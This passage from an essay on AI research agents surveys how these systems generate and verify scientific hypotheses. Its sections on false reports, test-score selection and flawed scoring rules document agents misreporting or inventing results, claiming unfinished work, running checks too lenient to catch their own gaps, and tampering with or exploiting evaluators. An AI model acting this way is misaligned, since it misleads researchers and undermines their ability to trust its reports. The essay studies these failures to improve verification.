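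One of their small examples shows that a candidate can pass the check without making physical sense. The known axiom is *x*² = *ay*², and the formula to explain is *b*²*x*² = *az*². Substituting the axiom into the formula gives *a*(*b*²*y*² − *z*²) = 0, so the formula follows if *z* = *by*, if *z* = −*by* or if *a* = 0. All three candidates pass, but if *a* is the mass of a pendulum, the last one requires the pendulum to have no mass.

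The check covers the second line of Peirce's schema, that if A were true, C would follow. It passes only axioms that imply the formula, but any number of those axioms can be false. Only observation can show which of them describes an actual pendulum. For the same reason, a proof checker could not establish whether the drug blocks a channel, even if someone wrote the whole mechanism as equations.

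### Testing hypotheses in the laboratory

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system, built on its Gemini models, that proposes hypotheses for laboratories to test. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. The Generation agent, a model with its own instructions, then searches the literature and simulates debates to produce hypotheses. A Reflection agent reviews them, a Ranking agent compares them, and an Evolution agent revises them. Two other agents detect near-duplicates and summarise recurring faults. The scientist can add ideas or objections at any time, and people decide which experiments to run.

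*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* describes quick reviews followed by fuller ones that search for outside evidence. The Reflection agent breaks complicated hypotheses into separate claims and examines each. Gottweis and colleagues gave this agent search tools, which stopped the system from hallucinating hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. Co-Scientist therefore suppresses a good deal of confabulation before laboratory testing. Its generation is also constrained from the start by instructions to produce plausible, testable hypotheses.

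Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The model runs a debate between two hypotheses, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. By the standard formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their debates. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. This shows that the system became better at producing hypotheses that win its own debates, but it is weaker evidence that the hypotheses became more likely to be true.

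Human experts' rankings were less decisive. The experts ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from best to worst on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given every system an average of about 2.5. The competing models also date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones might do better.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on three problems:

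- For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might be worth repurposing. Experts narrowed down the suggestions, and laboratories tested the selected ones on cells. Several drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells selectively, at concentrations that patients could plausibly receive.
- For liver fibrosis, it proposed new targets that affect how genes are switched on and off. Treatments aimed at them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.
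- For antibiotic resistance, researchers asked how certain pieces of mobile DNA come to be present in many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. The researchers had already found this in experiments that they had not yet published.

These results show that a pipeline of this kind can produce true and useful hypotheses. They don't establish its hit rate, because experts chose which suggestions to test, and the three problems were chosen as demonstrations. The antibiotic case was also unusually easy to check because the answer already existed, so ruling out a wrong proposal would have taken a few minutes of reading instead of months of work. A laboratory that tests a new mechanism can't expect to check proposals that quickly.

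In 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse introduced Robin, which uses laboratory results as feedback. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes it as a "lab-in-the-loop" system that links literature search, hypotheses, experimental planning and validation. People carry out the experiments, and one of Robin's agents analyses the data.

FutureHouse asked Robin for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. In the first round, the researchers tested ten of these drugs in cultured cells. A compound that inhibits an enzyme called ROCK stood out, and Robin used this result to propose more candidates. One was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and it worked even better.

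The experiment shows that ripasudil increases debris clearance in cultured cells, but not that it preserves sight. At this stage, a false candidate wastes some reagents and a few days of work. If it passes and goes on to a clinical trial, it can waste years and expose patients to a useless treatment. The damage from a mistake therefore depends on how much work follows before someone tests the candidate again.

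Neither system's successes are enough to calculate a false pass rate. For that, a laboratory would have to put compounds known to be inactive through the same test and count how many appear to work. Many laboratories already include a few as controls, but measuring a rate of 1% or 2% would take hundreds.

### Verifying with data and other models

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, works on machine learning, where experiments are programs. Its second version, released in 2025, proposes an idea, then writes and runs code to test it. It explores several variants of an experiment at once, as branches of a tree. The system tries to repair branches that crash, and a language model chooses which of the others to develop further. Another model, which can read images, checks the figures. The system then writes a paper. In a comparison of such systems, *The more you automate, the less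 you see* lists version 2 as automating every step from the hypothesis to the paper, but not peer review, which version 1 automated as well.

Running the code produces real measurements, so the system doesn't need to invent them. But a program can run without errors and still not test the hypothesis, and the system relies mostly on a model to judge whether it does. Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The human reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. One in three is a respectable result for a workshop, but the reviewers rejected two papers that the pipeline had passed.

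Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in late 2025, takes an existing dataset and a broad goal from the user. For up to 12 hours, it alternates between analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses, and its agents coordinate through a shared record of findings. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report cites either code or a publication, so a reader can trace where it came from.

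Edison Scientific had independent scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports, and they judged 79.4% accurate. The results varied by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Number checked | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining several findings | 19 | 57.9% |

The interpretations, which come closest in these reports to the blocked-channel mechanism, were the least reliable. With only 19 of them, the true accuracy rate could easily be ten or twenty percentage points higher or lower. Also, if a conclusion depends on three statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being accurate, and the errors are independent, all three will be accurate only about half the time.

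A fifth of the audited statements were wrong, but this does not give a false pass rate because the audit did not cover the hypotheses that Kosmos dropped. Each run may have dropped thousands of false hypotheses or very few. Given the errors in the audited statements, anyone who wants to rely on a Kosmos report has to check each statement, and the citations make this much easier.

Data analysis has a further weakness when a system can easily generate many hypotheses. Researchers commonly accept a pattern if chance alone would produce one as strong in fewer than 5% of cases. If a system tries 200 false hypotheses on the same dataset, about ten will pass. Testing those that pass on new data removes most of them, but collecting new data can be as expensive as a laboratory experiment.

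Language models are the cheapest verifiers for ideas expressed in ordinary words, but also the least reliable, partly because ordinary words can be interpreted in different ways. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example "Sam is a dragon", from which an English reader may infer that Sam is dangerous and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. In a formal language, someone has to write down what being a dragon implies, so every checker draws the same conclusion. A model reviewing the sentence "the drug creates a healthier environment for neurons" has to decide what it means first, and may choose an interpretation that makes it true.

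Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. Models learn from much the same literature, so if that literature is mistaken about a disease, three AI reviewers may all approve the same wrong mechanism.

### Which verifiers permit free generation

The table compares the verifiers. The 5% figure is the convention described above, and the 51% is Iyengar's figure for model judges on competition mathematics.

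| Verifier | False pass rate | Cost of one test | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates a score | Near zero if the score is exact, high if it has loopholes | Seconds to hours of computing | Yes, with an exact score |
| Proof checker | Near zero for the formal statement | Seconds to hours of computing | Yes, if someone checks the statement |
| Laboratory experiment | Often around 5% for a single test | Days to years | Only after careful ranking |
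| Data analysis | Around 5% for each hypothesis tried | Minutes to hours | Only with new data to confirm results |
| Language model | Up to 51% in published tests | Seconds | No |

By the earlier cost formula, unrestricted generation is worthwhile when tests are both cheap and strict, and only the first two verifiers are both. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. FunSearch's success is therefore a poor guide to how a freely guessing model would perform on the nerve disease.

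When tests are expensive, a developer can make the generator more cautious. In a study of biomedical hypotheses cited by He and Chen, adding more worked examples to the prompt made a model's proposals more often correct but less novel. A laboratory that can afford only three experiments might accept that trade-off, but AlphaEvolve's users would usually have no reason to.

Most pipelines also combine verifiers, using a cheap, lenient one to reduce the work of a strict, expensive one. Suppose the bold generator from the cost model produces 1,000 hypotheses, 20 of them true, and a model's review passes 90% of the true ones and half of the false ones. That leaves 18 true and 490 false hypotheses, too few true ones to justify believing any of them, but the laboratory has only 508 to test instead of 1,000. If its experiments detect 80% of true hypotheses and pass 5% of false ones, about 14 true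 and 25 false hypotheses pass, compared with 16 and 49 without the review. The review roughly halves both the cost of testing and the number of false passes, but loses one or two discoveries.

This calculation assumes that errors in the review and the experiment are unrelated. That is usually true when a language model does the review and the experiment uses cultured cells. Errors are much more likely to coincide when both checks use language models, or when one uses a model and the other uses a dataset drawn from the papers that model was trained on.

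A quick test can rule out a hypothesis by checking just one part of it. The blocked-channel mechanism requires the brain's immune cells to have that channel, and a public database of gene activity could show within minutes whether they make it. If they don't, the laboratory can drop the idea before using any mice. If they do, many false mechanisms would pass the same test, because immune cells make thousands of proteins unrelated to the disease.

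## How unsupported claims from generation enter verification

Channelling depends on a verifier that judges each candidate on evidence the generator neither invented nor shaped. Leakage happens when content or standards from one stage enter the other and impair its work. A leak into the verifier raises its false pass rate, and the rise often goes unnoticed because people usually measure that rate on tests without leaks. In the earlier cost model, the bold generator earned 520 at a false pass rate of 5%. If a leak doubled the rate to 10%, the generator would lose 460, and only 14% of the candidates that passed would be true.

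### False reports that become premises

A research pipeline passes text from one step to the next. If the search step in the drug example returns the invented 2019 paper, the planning step receives it in the same form as a real paper and may use it to choose a dose or target.

The literature that these systems search already contains invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, not just papers from AI pipelines. They counted cited titles that they could not find anywhere, subtracted the rate from before language models became common, and estimated that four large collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. They also tracked preprints with untraceable references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented citations remained in the published versions.

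Some invented titles now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A pipeline that checks a reference by searching for its title can find a record of a paper that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so their method would miss an invented title that enough authors had copied. A safer check is to open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim. This also catches real papers cited for claims they don't support, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

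Automatic detectors of invented references need checking too. *YouRA* (2026) reports an evaluation in which people confirmed 92 of 102 automatic flags for invented methods, but only 32 of 62 for nonexistent citations.

The results that AI agents report can also be false. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open problems, nearly all from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, each agent had to run computational experiments and write a paper. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then compared the papers with the agents' code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found mismatches between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not completed in 68. The check was strict, since a submission had to meet every criterion to pass. The best agent passed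 on 11 of its 15 papers.

Agents seem to misreport real numbers more often than they make numbers up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the size of a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind.

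Searching the files for the reported number is therefore a poor check, and it accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how many words the entry's label shares with the text around the number in the paper.
3. It repeats the process with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if its score is high enough and beats all ten.

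The program certified 85 results, and a human annotator agreed with 78 of them. It wrongly certified seven of the 53 unsupported results, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence and the annotators' instructions, accepted 19. But the program certified fewer than a quarter of all results, and most of the uncertified ones had proper support, so a failure to certify is a reason for someone to check the number rather than reject it.

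False results are also likely to survive in the parts of a paper that reviewers read least carefully. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that, against its instructions, reported experiments nobody had run, often in secondary analyses rather than the main results. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge model applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each submission. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues could certify only 14% of Claude's numbers with their program, compared with 63% of GPT's. They suspect that the judge mostly checked headline figures, which Claude reported correctly.

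Even a correctly copied number can mislead if the experiment differed from the one the paper describes. *Into the Unknown* reports on a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. *Beyond Execution* (2026) uses the term "methodological hallucinations" for cases where code runs but silently departs from the planned experiment. It says that limited computing power and missing software make it especially important to check for these cases.

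The most direct remedy is to stop the generator from reporting its own success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims held up. Written instructions didn't prevent this. The agent's claims matched its results only after the developers built checks into the system that the agent had to pass.

### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

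Real data can also give false support. Suppose the system searches patient records and notices that patients with one version of the channel's gene decline more slowly on the drug. It proposes the blocked channel to explain this pattern, then cites the same records as confirmation. The records were almost certain to fit, because the system would have proposed something else if it had found a different pattern.

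Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and disagree about whether prediction provides stronger support. Some argue that evidence supports a hypothesis equally well whichever came first, because the logical relation between them is the same. Others argue that a hypothesis gains more support from evidence discovered after it was proposed.

The philosopher John Worrall argued that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on whether someone used the evidence to construct it, not on when the evidence became known. Evidence that nobody used this way is use-novel. For example, astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it. Einstein checked drafts of general relativity against the anomaly but did not adjust any number in the theory to fit it, so on Worrall's view it could still count as strong support.

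Worrall also allowed that evidence can support one part of a theory and not another. Suppose the channel hypothesis doesn't specify how strongly the drug acts, and the system chooses the strength that best fits the records of 40 patients. Those records then support that strength if the mechanism is right, but they don't show that it is.

Double use is dangerous because a system that examines enough patterns will find some that pass a test by chance, as in the earlier example of 200 false hypotheses. A reviewer who knew about every pattern examined could correct for their number without asking whether the hypothesis or the data came first, but papers often leave out the patterns that didn't hold up.

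The usual remedy is to hold out some of the data before the search begins and use them once, for the final test. The held-out data stop being use-novel if the system revises its hypothesis after seeing its results on them. If a system tests ten unrelated false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge flagged 23 of the 135 submissions for using held-out data during development.

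Language models make use-novelty harder to establish, because a model's successful "prediction" may be recall of a result in its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on materials that entered a database after the training cutoff. Another solution is to invent a problem that has never appeared anywhere.

### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used an invented problem to test whether two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist version 2, choose data and results in misleading ways. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either satisfies or breaks a hidden rule, such as "there are exactly three triangles and the fourth shape is red". The systems had to develop a program that predicts whether a row satisfies the rule.

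Machine-learning researchers normally divide such examples into three sets. They train a program on the training data, use the validation data to choose among versions, and save the test data for a final estimate of how well the chosen version works. If they choose by test score instead, the estimate will tend to be too high. For example, if 20 versions are equally good and each test score has a standard error of one percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

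Luo and colleagues first checked whether the systems looked at the test answers during training by reversing 20% or 30% of those answers at random. Even a perfect program should then have scored only about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the answers, but four of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist still reported scores between 97% and 100%. In these runs and one other, the system had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. When a paper presents a score on made-up data as a score on the real data, it reports a false result.

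They then tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. They took a set of five experiments from each of 20 projects, with each set ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Each system chose from each set ten times. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

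| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

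Both systems relied on test scores, and The AI Scientist did so heavily. When the scores were reversed, about half the time it chose the experiment that was worst on the other data. Scores rarely conflict this much in real projects, so this finding shows that the bias exists but not how much it inflates a typical result.

Other choices were arbitrary instead of self-serving. When Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when the instructions included the best previous scores, it took 47% of its datasets from the easiest level, where those scores were highest. Luo and colleagues also supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one came first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist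 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs. The researchers found no sign that either system chose measures to flatter its results.

A reader of the finished paper can rarely detect any of this. Luo and colleagues tested a language model as an auditor on 800 cases, half of them flawed, after planting some of the flaws by hand. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. The share of flawed projects it passed fell from 53% to 22%, but it still flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in five were flawed, about 60% of the projects it flagged would be sound.

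Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers. *Beyond the Text* (2026) goes further and proposes rerunning experiments to check a paper's claims. But logs expose a bad selection only after the system has made it. A developer can prevent a bad selection by hiding test scores until the system has chosen what to report. Similarly, the drug researchers could decide which measurement will count before treating any mice.

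Both systems date from 2025, and the experiments used a single artificial problem, so newer systems may behave differently. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this improper selection.

### Errors that the generator and verifier share

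Adding a second check helps only as much as its errors differ from those of the first. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of false candidates will together pass 0.25%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will together pass 5%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, if each check has a false pass rate *f* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false candidates that pass both is

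*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

Language models' errors are often strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models acting as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the standard formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of votes and *ρ* is their average error correlation. If the same correlation applied to two checks that each passed 5% of false candidates, about 2.1% would pass both, eight times as many as with independent checks.

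Voting can even be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

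Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tended to be more similar. None of these studies tested scientific hypotheses, so they are only indirect evidence about how AI reviewers would judge a proposed mechanism.

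Models may also favour their own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models can recognise their own output and prefer it. A verifier with this preference would pass weak hypotheses more often when it had written them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* also cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models.

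A model may rate its own work highly for reasons other than self-preference. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a rival company's model, rejudge 30 of the submissions. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, which suggests that favouritism didn't cause the ranking. But it passed 12 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so a pass rate depends a good deal on the judge.

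Even a checker that is an ordinary program can share an error with the generator. In one project that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and copied the list of experiments from the first program. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete. A checker built from the original plan would have found the four missing experiments. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 projects by hand, and in 58 of them the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work.

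Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program that matches words and a language model that reads for meaning on 129 results they had not used to tune the program. Of these, 35 lacked proper support. The program wrongly accepted six of the 35, and the model wrongly accepted 11. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about two of the same unsupported results, but they both accepted only one. The numbers are small, and the program had selected the evidence that the model saw, but the result suggests that the two methods fail on different cases.

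A laboratory can measure how much a second check adds by running both checks on candidates known to be false and counting how many pass both. Multiplying the checks' separate false pass rates would assume that their errors are independent, which is what the laboratory needs to test.

### Flaws in the scoring rule

A scoring rule only approximates what researchers want, and a search for high scores favours candidates that exploit the difference. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the share of a top candidate's lead that reflects true quality is

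*σ*²(quality) / (*σ*²(quality) + *σ*²(error)),

where *σ*² is the variance, a measure of how much something varies among candidates. If quality and error vary equally, half of the lead comes from error. If the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, 80% of the lead does. A score that is accurate for typical candidates can therefore be misleading for the winner.

Loopholes like those that AlphaEvolve found are worse, because they cause very large scoring errors for a few candidates. Suppose one worthless program in 100,000 exploits a flaw that gives it a perfect score. A developer who tests the scoring rule on 1,000 random worthless programs has a 99% chance of missing the flaw. A search through a million such programs will find about ten that exploit it and rank them at the top. Generators that learn from past scores, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, will also produce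 more programs like them.

A candidate that wins by exploiting a loophole in the scoring rule is similar to a confabulation, since its apparent success is unsupported. But a search of the files would confirm its score, because the verifier did produce it. Even with honest reporting and good records, the error would go unnoticed unless someone questioned the rule.

How often this happens depends on the setting. In *Into the Unknown*, where the agents had instructions about proper conduct, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that submissions failed only about 1% of the criteria against presenting fixed values as computed results. They also cite other studies in which agents tampered with evaluation code when they had the chance, or exploited the tests when researchers made a task impossible.

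Preventing the generator from editing the evaluator stops tampering but doesn't close existing loopholes. A second scoring rule that measures the same goal differently can reveal them, as long as the generator never receives its scores. If the first score keeps rising while the second stays flat, the search has probably found a flaw in the first rule. People should then examine the leading candidates, repair the rule and rescore the stored candidates. Otherwise, the system will keep showing the old exploits to the model as good examples.

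Laboratory measurements can have similar flaws. If the drug researchers score compounds only by how much they reduce the inflammatory protein, a compound that kills the cells may score well. They can prevent this by also counting the living cells.

### Conjectures that lose their labels

Careless rewriting can turn a conjecture into a false report even if nobody invents a source or a number. In the drug example, the generator writes, "One untested possibility is that the drug blocks this channel." A summary shortens this to "possible channel blocking", and the planning step proposes an experiment to find the dose at which the drug blocks the channel. The draft paper then begins, "Because the drug blocks this channel …", which presents the guess as established.

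Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how a conversation with a model can have the same effect. A researcher suggests an idea, the model elaborates on it, and the researcher treats the elaboration as established in the next question. After a long exchange, the researcher may no longer be able to tell which parts came from a paper, which from the model and which from their own interpretation.

A provenance record prevents this by storing where each claim came from and what supports it. A claim's source is separate from its support, because both people and models can propose true or false mechanisms. *YouRA* offers some evidence that tracing claims to their support helps. Its system keeps such records, and two automatic analysers agreed that 27 of its 30 papers rested on real data, compared with 11 and 17 of 30 for two other systems. The systems also differ in other ways, so the records may not account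 for the whole gap.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use "verification debt" to mean the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea creates no debt while people treat it as provisional, but it does once they use it in a later claim or decision without examining it. The debt grows as more work depends on the idea. For example, if the idea is that a drug acts by blocking a particular channel, an experiment that assumes the channel matters and compares doses relies on the idea, while an experiment that tests whether the drug blocks the channel does not.

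They propose a map of the project to track this debt. It connects questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and records who proposed and who checked each item. If a test contradicts the blocked-channel claim, the researchers can use the connections to find and review everything that depends on it. They can also use the map to spot circular support, as when a model's summary cites a draft that took the claim from an earlier summary by the same model.

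Celik and Al-Hashimi's framework puts decision gates before important decisions. At each gate, the researchers must either check the claims the decision depends on or have a named person accept the remaining debt. Exploration continues freely between gates, so the framework is compatible with channelling. AI agents could help maintain the map, but only people could mark a claim as verified. However, a neat map can make a weak argument look stronger than it is, and a recorded check may have been superficial.

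For the examination at each gate, Celik and Al-Hashimi proposed the PAUSE protocol in November 2026. Its five steps could apply to the drug as follows:

1. *Pin down the claim.* The researchers separate "the drug blocks this channel" from "blocking this channel protects neurons", since one may be true without the other.
2. *Ask and challenge.* They ask what would change their minds, such as evidence that the drug also works in animals without the channel.
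3. *Uncover assumptions and alternatives.* They notice that the mechanism requires the drug to reach the brain, and consider whether lower blood pressure could explain the same results.
4. *Scrutinise the evidence.* They open the cited papers and check the data, instead of asking the model whether its claim is correct.
5. *Exercise judgement.* They accept, revise, reject or defer the claim for a stated use, and record the reasons and any checks still to do.

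The stated use matters because a claim may be good enough for one purpose but not another. The researchers could accept the blocked-channel claim as a reason to run a test in cells but defer it as a reason to treat patients. At the writing step, the record then shows that the mechanism is still a conjecture.

PAUSE is a proposal, and nobody has published results from a trial of it. Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate it with an imagined robotics project, in which a team defers a claim after noticing that it had tuned its new controller more carefully than the baseline. They suggest giving researchers tasks with planted errors and comparing PAUSE with unrestricted use of AI, a generic checklist and a simple delay of the same length. The delay is an important control because any benefit might come from more time to think. A trial would also need to measure how long PAUSE takes, since a generator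 that produces hundreds of conjectures a day could easily create more decisions than people can examine.

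## How verification narrows what is generated

Leakage also happens in the opposite direction, when a pipeline's standards for accepting hypotheses start to determine which ones its generator proposes. Ideas that might have passed a fair test then never reach the verifier.

Suppose the laboratory finds that the drug helps animals without the channel as much as animals with it. This is feedback about results, and the generator should drop the blocked channel as an explanation and propose another. Now suppose a reviewer rejects the mechanism before anyone tests it because no published paper mentions it. This is feedback about acceptability, and it provides little evidence of whether the drug blocks the channel. But a generator that learns from it will propose fewer mechanisms that are missing from the literature.

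A system can use feedback about results without making its hypotheses more alike. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that a search guided by earlier evidence produced a wider range of hypotheses than standard search. The gain seemed to come from how the system chose experiments, not from updating the model's beliefs. But when a generator learns from results by repeating whatever passed, its hypotheses can become less varied.

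### Training on answers that pass

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. To see how this affects a model's range, researchers measure pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

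In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained this way on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

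Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

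Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had guessed the right answers. They read one model's reasoning on the hardest school math problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions could solve more problems than its base model.

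GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the narrowing to the goal of training itself. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a common form of this penalty, the ideal outcome of training gives two answers *a* and *b* probabilities in the ratio

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] × exp[(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/*β*],

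where π₀ is the probability before training, *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.001, an answer whose reward is just 0.01 higher becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other. If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays the same. A model that wrote a conventional proof 99 times for every unconventional one would ideally still do so after training, although both proofs are correct.

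This explains why training doesn't correct an existing imbalance, but not why a rare correct answer would become even rarer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. A real model usually can't match the ideal distribution exactly, and when the penalty is weak, training favours any change that raises the share of valid answers, even one that eliminates most of the different valid answers.

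As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues give good but unlikely answers a higher reward, chosen so that all good answers have equal probability in the ideal outcome. For the two proofs, with *β* at 0.001, the unconventional proof would need a bonus of only about 0.005. The researchers report that the change increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

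### How much training really loses

Later work has challenged the claim that this training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

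They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

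Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with this method and with a standard one, on a general mathematics benchmark and a set of competition problems.

| Training | General, 1 attempt | General, 256 attempts | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
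| Standard | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Concentrated on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The method kept most of the gain at one attempt and avoided the loss at 256 attempts. The competition set has only 30 problems, so the 10-point improvement over the base model is three problems.

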